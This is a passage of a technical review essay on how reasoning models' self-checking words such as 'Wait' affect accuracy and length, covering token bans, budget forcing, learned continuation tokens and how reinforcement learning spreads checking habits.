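In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) present NoWait, a method that suppresses certain words in a model's output. They compiled the list from frequent words in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. It includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify", as well as more ordinary words such as "but", "another", "now" and "any". For each model, they banned every token that contains a listed word, apart from accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". Before the model chooses each token, the program gives the banned ones a very low score, so the model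 almost never picks them.

The paper's headline figure is that traces become "up to 27%–51%" shorter across five families of models, which include models for images and video. On written mathematics, the reductions ranged from 13% to 31%:

| Model | Problem set | Accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% → 95.5% | −30% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | −16% |
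| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% → 96.0% | −28% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% → 69.3% | −26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% → 96.7% | −13% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% → 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |

These sets have 30 or 40 problems each, so most of the differences in accuracy amount to one or two problems. These differences are not evidence that these three models needed the banned words for mathematics.

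Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit self-reflection is not essential for advanced reasoning, but their examples show that some of it survived the ban. Qwen3-32B had to solve two equations for positive numbers x and y. Without the ban, it reached x = 27 and y = 9, substituted them into both equations, and then kept returning to the problem, deriving essentially the same algebra five times. With the ban, it still discarded the impossible root and tested its solution in both equations, but only once. Wang and colleagues say that NoWait does not prevent self-reflection and only leads models to skip the unnecessary part.

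Models can also get around the ban on individual words. In one printed trace, a vision model wrote the Chinese words for "any" and "another" in the middle of English sentences, and the Spanish word for "other". All three English words were banned.

### Banning only the hesitant "Wait"

A more selective ban would remove confirmatory checks and keep corrective ones. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* attempts this using the probability of the word that opens the check. In the traces examined, words such as "Wait" were less probable on average at the start of self-affirming reflections than at the start of other reflections.

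Having a model continue several times from the same point helps show whether it was likely to check its work there or did so by chance. At one point in a problem about arranging books, all four continuations began with a double-check. At another, one continuation began with "Wait" and the other three continued the calculation. The paper associates the second pattern with self-affirmation, so many confirmatory checks may begin almost by chance.

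The same trace shows that a model can approve a wrong calculation. The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange three maths books and five English books if each group must stay together. The right count is 2 × 3! × 5!, or 1,440. During its second check, the model multiplied 6 × 3! × 5! to get 4,320 and wrote, "Yes, that's correct."

The method blocks "wait" whenever the model gives it a probability below a chosen threshold. The threshold in the second column of this table is the one behind the paper's headline result for each model. Accuracy and length are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

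| Model | Threshold | Accuracy | Change in length | Change in length at threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.9 | 64.9% → 64.2% | −18.7% | −6.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.7 | 81.3% → 82.0% | −14.3% | −4.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.7 | 88.2% → 88.2% | −11.1% | −0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.7 | 92.2% → 92.1% | −9.1% | −2.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 92.5% → 91.9% | −8.4% | −2.7% |

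A threshold of 0.3 or lower is supposed to remove self-affirming reflections while leaving most others alone, but it saves little text. Most of the reported savings come from much higher thresholds, which also block many confident uses of "wait". The results therefore support the claim that removing many of a model's "waits" does little harm to accuracy, but are weaker evidence that the method picks out the useless checks.

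### Models can check without the words

*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) directly tests whether suppressing words such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "I" also removes the checks. It covers two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers either banned the tokens, as in NoWait, or prompted the model to avoid the words and use formal, objective language. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each response contained real verification or revision, whatever words introduced it.

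With the tokens banned, the 7-billion-parameter model still reflected in almost all of the GSM8K responses where it had reflected before. In one response, it wrote, "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem, and noticed that it had left out the sister's apples. This check corrected its answer from 170 to 350 without using the word "wait".

The prompt instruction, by contrast, turned many of the same model's reflective responses on GSM8K into non-reflective ones. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, it sometimes made "wait" more frequent, even though the model had been told to avoid the word. A model can keep checking after the word is suppressed, and may still use the word when an instruction discourages checking.

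Yu and colleagues' results could be biased because they relied on a single judge's labels. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model judges with human experts on 60 sentences written before and after reinforcement learning. The experts' labels implied that revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences, while one judge's labels implied a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. The other judge's labels also implied a rise.

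Kou and colleagues give another reason not to equate the word "wait" with the behaviour. They examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still wrote the word fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Other common openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace it. Models can therefore improve greatly without using the usual words for reflection. Because the study counts words, it doesn't show whether these models check their work in plainer language.

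Keyword counts are an imprecise measure of checking. A count of "wait" includes uses that don't mark checks, and it misses cases where a model substitutes its solution into the original equation without announcing a check. Long and colleagues' definition would probably miss these cases too, because it requires an explicit reference to the model's own reasoning.

For the same reason, stable accuracy under a word ban does not show that checks are useless. The model may have kept the checks it needed and worded them differently. Experiments that cut the reasoning short are more informative. Kang and colleagues found that early stopping reduced accuracy, though probe-guided early stopping reduced it less.

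### When suppression lowers accuracy

Some models lost a great deal of accuracy when researchers suppressed the words:

| Study | Model | Problem set | Suppression | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | Token ban | 78.0% → 61.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | Token ban | 74.6% → 60.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | Token ban | 70.0% → 56.7% |
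| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | Token ban | 69.2% → 63.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | EMMA-mini (images) | Token ban | 34.8% → 27.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | Token ban | 15.1% → 10.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | Prompt | 15.1% → 6.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MMLU-Pro | Prompt | 38.7% → 32.7% |
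| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | Prompt | 91.2% → 87.7% |

The three smaller Qwen3 models, which were trained by distillation, lost more accuracy on harder benchmarks. Their accuracy changed by three points or less on AMC 2023, but they lost about five points on AIME 2024 and between 13 and 17 on AIME 2025. Qwen3-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, lost only about two points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the form of the traces they learned from and cannot verify their work properly without the familiar words. But the distilled models were also smaller, so size could explain part of the difference.

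Banning more words can also cut too much from a response. When the self-affirmation method blocked "but" and "alternatively" as well as "wait", at a threshold of 0.9, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 44% shorter. Its accuracy fell from 64.9% to 62.4% on average and from 31.7% to 24.6% on AIME 2024.

These losses don't all come from missing checks, because banning any common words can disrupt a model's writing. When Yu and colleagues banned random words such as "large", "left" and "total", accuracy was lower than with the reflection words banned in all eight combinations of model and problem set. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.7% when the prompt told it to avoid reflection words and 87.6% when the prompt told it to avoid random ones. The loss with the prompt may have come from the wording of the instruction or from having to follow it.

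Some of the gains are equally uncertain. Yu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 21.6% of the AIME 2024 problems without suppression and 23.4% with the token ban. In the self-affirmation experiments, which had a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the same model averaged 13,782 tokens per problem and solved 50.8%. Under the shorter limit, anything that shortens responses can raise accuracy by letting more of them finish, so the gain from the ban may have more to do with the limit than with the checks.

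Overall accuracy also combines problems where the model's first candidate answer was wrong with problems where it was right. A ban could prevent equal numbers of useful corrections and harmful changes of mind, and so appear to have no effect.

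## What happens when a model is made to continue with "Wait"?

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing with "Wait", which adds checks that a model would not have made on its own. Banning the word instead suppresses checks that the model would otherwise make.

### The procedure

A single program can lengthen a trace or cut it short. It has two settings, a limit of B tokens and a number C of forced extensions, and works as follows:

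1. The model writes the next token of its trace.
2. If the trace has reached B tokens, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its final answer.
3. If the model produces the marker itself and the program has forced fewer than C extensions, the program removes the marker, appends "Wait" and returns to step 1.
4. If the model produces the marker after C extensions, the program accepts it and the model writes its final answer.

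The program only cuts traces short when C is zero, and only lengthens them when B is very high. The model gets no information in either case about whether its answer is right.

In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, their model s1-32B counted the r's in "raspberry". It went through the word letter by letter but skipped an r, listing r as the seventh letter and y as the eighth, and arrived at 2. When it would have stopped, the program appended "Wait". The model then wrote that it should re-read the question carefully, spelled the word again and found three. In its final response, the model attributed the mistake to "a quick reading of the word", although the trace shows a slow count with one letter missing.

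This check corrected an error, but the program would have appended the same "Wait" after a correct count. Because forced checks occur whether or not they are needed, they measure what a model achieves when made to check, but cannot show whether it starts checks at the right moments.

It also measures this at an unpromising point in the trace. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts models' unprompted "waits" by whether they come before or after the probability of the answer jumps. The earlier ones tend to extend or redirect the reasoning ("Wait, but actually"), while the later ones tend to introduce a double-check or a restatement. A forced "Wait" comes when the model has tried to stop, so it will usually come after the jump.

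Forcing lets the researcher control the length of the reasoning. Without it, models write more when they are struggling with a problem, so long responses can be less accurate on average even if the extra reasoning helps. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled responses to AIME 2024 problems until every trace fitted under a set limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens, probably because traces tend to be short when the model was on the right track from the start. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), which tests small reasoning models on auction bids, calls forcing "a measurement device" and treats the unforced run as the result that matters in practice.

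### Two more problems out of thirty

To make s1-32B, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a conventional model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Without forced extensions, s1-32B solved 50.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. When the researchers blocked its end-of-reasoning marker two, four or six times, accuracy reached 56.7% before levelling off at six. Blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

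AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each attempted once, so the gain is from 15 correct answers to 17. The uncertainty on such a small set is large. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two training sets whose AIME scores differed by one problem, their 95% interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 percentage points.

Budget forcing also raised accuracy on the two larger sets, from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH500 and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA-Diamond, but these gains combine the effects of capping the model's reasoning and extending it. A cap of about 30,000 tokens, without any extension, gave 93.0% and 57.6%, because it let a model stuck in a loop give its best guess. The extensions therefore added nothing on MATH500 and two points on GPQA-Diamond, or four questions out of 198.

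Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether the word matters. They blocked the marker twice and appended different strings:

| Treatment | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Two extensions, no string | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Two extensions, "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Two extensions, "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
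| Two extensions, "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" beat "Hmm" by one AIME problem and tied with it on the other sets, so there is little evidence that "Wait" is special. The row without a string is more informative, because it shows that preventing the model from stopping, with no word added, made it solve 14 fewer problems on MATH500. Adding either "Hmm" or "Wait" avoided that loss. Without a cue for how to continue, longer reasoning did not help and may have done harm.

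### Cutting traces short explains most of the curve

Muennighoff and colleagues plotted accuracy against the length of the trace and found a clear rise. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined shortening and extending the trace separately and found that most of the rise reflects the accuracy lost when traces are cut short. A tighter limit forces the model to answer more problems before it has finished working on them. The overall rise therefore doesn't show that a model benefits from being made to continue after it has finished.

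Wu found the same curve in two conventional Qwen2.5 models that had not been trained on reasoning traces. Their correct answers started to become wrong once the token limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed. s1 tolerated larger cuts and could still answer correctly after losing two-thirds of its output, which fits the redundancy other studies found in long traces.

A newer model has a similar curve. In *ThinkBit* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B got 74.2% right on MATH-500 when a program ended its reasoning after 1,000 tokens, 82.4% after 4,000, 90.0% after 16,000 and 90.2% when it stopped on its own. But a forced stop can also raise accuracy. A heavily compressed version of the same model scored 41.4% with a forced stop at 16,000 tokens and 27.8% without one, apparently because many of its traces ran on without giving an answer.

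Extending the traces gave Wu much less regular results. With one "Wait", s1 solved one of two particular AIME problems, and with two it solved the other one instead. After the fourth extension, its accuracy went up and down because it kept changing its answer to a single problem. In another example, a model was asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger and first chose 9.11. After one "Wait", it aligned the decimal places and correctly chose 9.8. After a second "Wait", it went back to 9.11 on the grounds that it has "a larger whole number part".

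Without knowing the right answer, nobody could tell at which "Wait" to stop. Wu then appended "Wait" twice in three runs of the 30 AIME problems, leaving out one DeepSeek-V3 run that produced nonsense:

| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" | Second continuation identical to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
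| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% | 55.6% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the only one of these four models that reasons at length by default. It gave 90 answers over three runs of 30 problems, and 20 of them were wrong at first. The first "Wait" changed one answer. Since accuracy stayed the same, that change must have replaced one wrong answer with another, so the forced check corrected none of the 20 errors. In more than half of the cases, the second continuation copied the first one verbatim, often after an opening such as "Let's re-check this", which Wu calls fake reflection.

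Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct changed its answer far more often, in 27 of 90 cases, but had a net gain of only one correct answer because it could rarely solve the problems.

Wu's result for the distilled model may understate the benefit of budget forcing. Wu let each model complete its response, then appended "Wait" and sent the whole conversation back, instead of blocking the end-of-thinking marker. A model that has already given a final answer may be less likely to revise it than one that is still reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still kept 96.7% of its answers when Wu made the sampling more random.

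### Accuracy rises and then falls

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, extended traces much further by blocking the marker in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the smallest model normally wrote 385 tokens of reasoning and got 82.2% right. When forced extensions raised the average to 1,100 tokens, accuracy rose to 87.3%, but by 15,980 tokens it had fallen to 70.3%. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

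Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gain is an illusion. In their explanation, "Wait" does not improve the reasoning and only makes the answers more varied. They illustrate this with a model whose answers follow a bell curve along a line, and a reward that follows another bell curve around the right answer. If m is the distance between the two centres and S is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is

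$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S}}\exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2S}\right)$$

The average reward increases with S until S = m² and then decreases. For example, with m = 3 it is 0.004 at S = 1, 0.081 at S = 9 and 0.038 at S = 100. Adding a little spread lets some answers land near the target, but adding too much scatters most of them far away. If the model's typical answer is already on target (m = 0), any extra spread lowers the average reward.

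The bell curves reproduce the shape of the results but describe arithmetic poorly. In the bell-curve model, a near miss earns part of the reward, and a wider spread is likely to cover the target. But a sum is either right or wrong, and randomly changing a wrong number will rarely produce the right one. To gain 5.1 points on GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had to correct at least 29% of its wrong answers. That seems hard to do without some useful recalculation, unless the extensions only helped it present its answers in a form that the grading recognised.

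To support their explanation, Ghosal and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's final answers after each extension. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points. By about 16,000 tokens, entropy had reached 3.0 and accuracy had dropped to 78.3%, compared with 83.2% for ordinary reasoning. An entropy of 3.0 is too high for that accuracy if it covers only the answers. Even if the unit is bits, the wrong answers to a typical problem would have to be spread over more than a thousand different values. The measure probably includes differences in how the model words its final response, so it is weak evidence that the answers themselves became so varied.

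The decline is more convincing than the explanation for it. If checks repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones at constant rates, accuracy would level off, so the later checks must have been worse than the early ones. The cause could be repetitive loops or the length of the text, since traces of 16,000 tokens are far longer than anything this model normally writes for a school problem.

Ghosal and colleagues also used the same number of tokens to sample many separate responses and take the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, enough for roughly 40 ordinary traces, this method raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points, while repeatedly adding "Wait" lowered it by 11.8.

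### A learned replacement for "Wait"

"Wait" may be a poor way to ask for a check. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) added a new token to the vocabulary of the same three distilled models and used reinforcement learning to learn a meaning for it. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The new token's embedding started as a copy of the one for "Wait", and training changed only those numbers. During training, the program replaced the end-of-thinking marker with the new token once per response.

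They compared the learned token with fixed words and with an explicit instruction, "Critique your previous step and try again". They allowed up to three extensions and set a limit of 9,216 tokens. To reduce noise, they sampled each AIME problem 64 times and each GSM8K problem six times.

| Model | Problem set | No extension | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Critique instruction | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
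| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.1% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.1% | 83.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 24.5% | 23.9% | 23.1% | 24.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 94.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 78.4% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 38.4% | 35.7% | 41.3% |

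Adding "Wait" raised all three models' GSM8K scores by more than the sampling noise (standard errors were about 0.2 to 0.4 points). "Hmm" helped nearly as much. The instruction that most clearly asks for a check didn't help, and it lowered the smallest model's score by two points. These models respond better to a word that often begins a reflection in their training traces than to an instruction to reflect.

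On AIME 2024, neither Qwen model improved by much, even with the learned token. Ringel and colleagues suggest that the problems are too hard for the models. The 9,216-token limit may also contribute, because many AIME traces nearly reach it before the model tries to stop, which leaves little room for an extension.

#### How much of the gain is formatting?

Ringel and colleagues found a second source of improvement, unrelated to checking. A standard grading program accepts an answer only if the model puts it in a special box. Under this strict grading, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.0% on GSM8K without extensions, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the learned token. The learned token therefore appeared to raise the score by about 15 points, and "Wait" to lower it by about 3.

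The figures in the table come from a more lenient method, in which a second language model judged any answer the program could not read. Under this method, the gain from the learned token shrank to under six points, and "Wait" went from a three-point loss to a two-point gain. "Wait" had reduced the share of boxed answers from 83% to 77%, while the learned token had raised it to 96%. The training reward included a term for the box, so training had partly optimized the token for good formatting. Ringel and colleagues report strict grades only for the two Qwen models, so the Llama model's 15-point gain is harder to interpret.

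#### Answers fixed and answers spoiled

In one GSM8K problem, a farmer's chickens lay 252 eggs a day, and he sells the eggs at $2 a dozen. The 1.5-billion-parameter model invented a flock of 27 chickens laying 252 eggs each and calculated weekly earnings of $7,938. After the learned token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the right answer, $294.

The opening "no" could mean that the model had noticed the invented chickens, or that the token makes it reject whatever comes before. Checking how often right answers become wrong can distinguish the two. On GSM8K, with the same settings as in the table, about 7% of this model's answers were right only with the learned token and 2% were right only without it. The token thus corrected about a third of the wrong answers and made under 3% of the right ones wrong, which suggests the model was not discarding its answers at random.

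On AIME 2024, both figures were 9%. Two ordinary runs of the same model would also differ equally often in each direction, because each run samples its words at random. The changes on AIME are therefore not evidence that the extra reasoning had any effect.

### Extending only when the model is unsure

Forced checks might be more useful if the program used them only for doubtful answers. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on AIME 2025 with Phi-4-reasoning-plus and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (14 and 70 billion parameters).

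Every 1,000 tokens, their program makes the model give an answer and reads the probability of each of the answer's tokens. The answer's *certainty* is the lowest of these probabilities. If the model answers 204 and the three digits have probabilities of 0.99, 0.62 and 0.97, the certainty is 0.62. In the basic method, the program ends the reasoning once certainty reaches a threshold such as 0.99. With this method, the 14-billion-parameter model used about 1,060 fewer tokens per problem, and its accuracy fell from 47.7% to 46.6%.

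A second version adds budget forcing. When the model tries to stop, the program measures the model's certainty and appends "Wait" if it is below the threshold. Nogueira and colleagues describe the results without giving accuracy figures. The 14-billion-parameter model did about as well as before, the 70-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse, and the forced text used up most of the tokens that early stopping had saved.

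Better timing alone therefore did not make forced checks worthwhile. One likely reason is that a model's least certain answers are often to problems it cannot solve, so checking them doesn't help even when the doubt is justified. The 14-billion-parameter model found most of its right answers within 10,000 tokens, and reasoning beyond 25,000 tokens added very few.

Another reason is that average certainty, which began between 0.2 and 0.4, kept rising towards 1 as the traces grew, long after accuracy had flattened. A program that forces a model to continue until it is certain may therefore stop because the model has become surer of its answer without finding or correcting any error.

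### Newer models and other ways to continue

Most of these tests used models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether models trained with reinforcement learning would make better use of "Wait". Newer studies often use "Wait" as a diagnostic. *Budget Internalization* (2026), for instance, appends it to traces from a Qwen3.5-4B model trained under a fixed token limit, to see whether the model can still benefit from more reasoning.

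Forcing a model to continue may make it write text unlike what it usually produces. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 finished over 99% of its responses to a set of competition problems within 16,000 tokens, although it can read more than 260,000. Forcing it past 16,000 tokens would therefore make a response longer than almost all of those it normally writes for these problems.

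The method in *Reasoning Cache* avoids this by having the model repeatedly reason for a while, write a summary and start a new trace from the summary alone. On a set of olympiad problems, it did better with 256,000 tokens per problem than a majority vote over 16 separate responses of 16,000 tokens each. Ghosal and colleagues found that separate attempts beat continued reasoning, but they continued the reasoning by repeating "Wait". Continuing can evidently be the better choice if the model has a workable way to build on its earlier work.

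### Error detection, a second attempt or more computation?

When "Wait" raises accuracy, the model may have detected an error. It may also have solved the problem again without judging the first answer, or benefited from the additional computation. Ringel and colleagues' work on formatting adds a fourth possibility. Different controls can separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
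| The model detects an error | Count changes to right and wrong answers separately, or compare traces with and without a planted error |
| The model makes a new attempt | Compare with a new response to the same problem |
| The model benefits from more computation | Add the same number of tokens without asking for a check |
| The model completes or formats its answer better | Use the same token limit and accept answers in any format |

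A new attempt cannot raise average accuracy by itself. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability a on each of two independent attempts, and the second answer replaces the first. The chance of fixing a wrong answer is (1 − a)·a, and the chance of spoiling a right one is a·(1 − a). These are equal, so average accuracy doesn't change. It rises only if the second attempt is better than the first or the model can select the correct answer when the two differ. A majority vote works because it adds a rule for choosing among the attempts.

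The evidence against the computation explanation is only suggestive. In s1, extending the reasoning without adding a string gave the model more tokens but no improvement on any of the three sets. However, those continuations may have differed in length from the ones that followed "Wait". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which studies how reasoning changes a model's interpretation of words like "some", uses a stricter design. It compares an inserted sentence with two control sentences of exactly 26 tokens each, one of which only recommends careful reasoning. A similar control for budget forcing would also have to match the length of what the model writes after the insertion.

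Planting an error would give the clearest test of detection. Kou and colleagues prepare two copies of a partial solution, one with correct steps and one with a single arithmetic error, and record how often the model writes a word such as "wait" within the next two sentences. Their test covers reflections that the model starts itself, but it could be adapted to forced checks by adding "Wait" to the end of both copies. The share of cases in which the model then rejects the last step would give the detection rate for the copy with the error and the false-alarm rate for the correct copy.

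## Why does training produce so much checking?

Models write most of their checks without "Wait" being inserted to prompt them. Rewarding correct final answers could make these checks common because they fix wrong answers, or only because they tend to appear in responses that succeed.

### Every token gets the same credit

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of G responses, scores them, and computes an *advantage* for each response i from its reward $R_i$:

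$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the tokens of a response more probable in the future, and a negative one makes them less probable. The formula has no term for individual tokens, so every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it is a "Wait" that led the model to correct its answer or a "Wait" that led it to redo a finished sum.

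For example, take eight responses to one question. Six are right and get a reward of 1, and two are wrong and get 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right responses have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. If "let me double-check" appears once in five of the right responses and once in one of the wrong ones, the net push on the phrase is

$$5 \times 0.577 - 1 \times 1.732 \approx +1.15$$

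The phrase becomes more probable. The advantages of the two responses without it add up to −1.15, so whatever they contain in its place becomes less probable. This calculation doesn't depend on what the checks did. All five right responses could have reached the right answer before the check, and the check in the wrong response could have confirmed the wrong answer.

More generally, let a be the share of responses that are right, and let $q_{\text{right}}$ and $q_{\text{wrong}}$ be the shares of right and wrong responses that contain the phrase. Then

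$$\text{push} = G\sqrt{a(1-a)}\,\left(q_{\text{right}} - q_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

If a phrase is equally common in right and wrong responses, say in three of six right ones and one of two wrong ones, training doesn't make it more or less likely. A phrase therefore has to be associated with success to spread, but it doesn't have to cause that success.

The push is also zero when all eight responses are right, because they all have the same reward. A model that always gets 2 plus 3 right receives no signal to stop re-checking its answer, unless the developer adds a penalty on length. It can learn to check its answers on harder questions, where some responses fail, and keep the habit on easy ones. This is probably part of why models overthink easy problems.

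A few real corrections could also sustain many checks that change nothing. Suppose one of the five right responses that contained a check in the example first reached a wrong answer, which the check then fixed. Without that correction, five of the eight responses would be right and three wrong, and the push on the phrase would be only +0.52. One correction among six checks therefore accounts for more than half of the push, but the four checks that confirmed a right answer get the same credit as the one that fixed an error. This could explain how checks became so common in the models Kang and colleagues studied, even though corrective reflections usually made up less than 2% of all reflections.

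### The "aha moment" was already in the base model

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a phrase that the model never writes, so the model must already do some checking to begin with. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how DeepSeek-R1 reasons, R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model without any post-training. DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's "aha moment" as emerging during reinforcement learning.

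Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for the same behaviour before reinforcement learning. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions in the format used for R1-Zero, and the model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". On a question about Pascal's Triangle, it broke off with "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

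Liu and colleagues also found such reflections in nearly all the other base models they tested. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" and "re-evaluate", while Llama models tended to write "think again". They suggest that these patterns come from the text each family was trained on.

Their counts are fairly strict. Both a keyword list and GPT-4o-mini had to find reflection, and the list excluded "wait" because it produced too many false hits. But a question counted if both methods found reflection in just one of eight responses, so the results show that base models can reflect, though they are weaker evidence of how often they do. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a behaviour that was already there, which fits Kou and colleagues' finding that models whose base versions hardly ever wrote "wait" rarely started writing it.

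*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) presents three examples of self-verification and backtracking as strong evidence that reinforcement learning produces these behaviours. The examples come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning on worked examples. They can't show that the behaviours were absent before reinforcement learning, especially since the model had already gone through instruction tuning.

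### Why would checks accompany right answers?

Checks may be more common in right responses because some checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. Kang and colleagues found evidence of this, though mostly on MATH500. On AIME, models corrected only a few percent of their wrong first answers. This is some evidence against the idea that corrections on hard problems cause the habit of checking, but it comes from models that had finished training. Checks might have corrected more errors earlier in training, when the models made more simple mistakes.

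The token limit can create the same association even when the checks correct nothing. Suppose a model always double-checks just before its final answer, and four of its eight responses run out of tokens before that point and score zero. The phrase then appears in all four correct responses and none of the wrong ones, so the push is +4, over three times as large as in the first example.

It is unclear whether this happened in practice. Liu and colleagues excluded cut-off responses from their length comparison. Among the rest, R1-Zero's wrong responses averaged about 8,200 characters and its correct ones about 5,000, so the wrong responses had more room for checks. The limit should also discourage checks partway through a solution, since each one uses tokens and makes a cut-off more likely.

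Checks and right answers might also share a cause. A model that understands a problem may set out its work neatly, finish early and have a clear result to check, while a confused attempt may never produce anything worth checking.

Liu and colleagues measured the overall association between reflection and accuracy, whatever its cause. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. For each question, they compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection, which rules out differences in difficulty between questions. In nearly half of the comparisons, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Responses with a phrase are more accurate than those without it exactly when the phrase is more common among right responses than among wrong ones, so these comparisons directly estimate whether training pushes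 the model toward reflection or away from it.

The mixed result doesn't show that reflection spread without helping. Training should, on balance, reinforce a behaviour while it is spreading, but this effect should be close to zero once the behaviour's frequency settles, and Liu and colleagues took their measurements after training had ended. "No more accurate" also includes ties, which will be common on questions that R1-Zero nearly always answers correctly. If the model tends to reflect when an attempt is going badly, responses with reflection can also be less accurate than the others even though reflection improved them.

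### Longer answers without better checks

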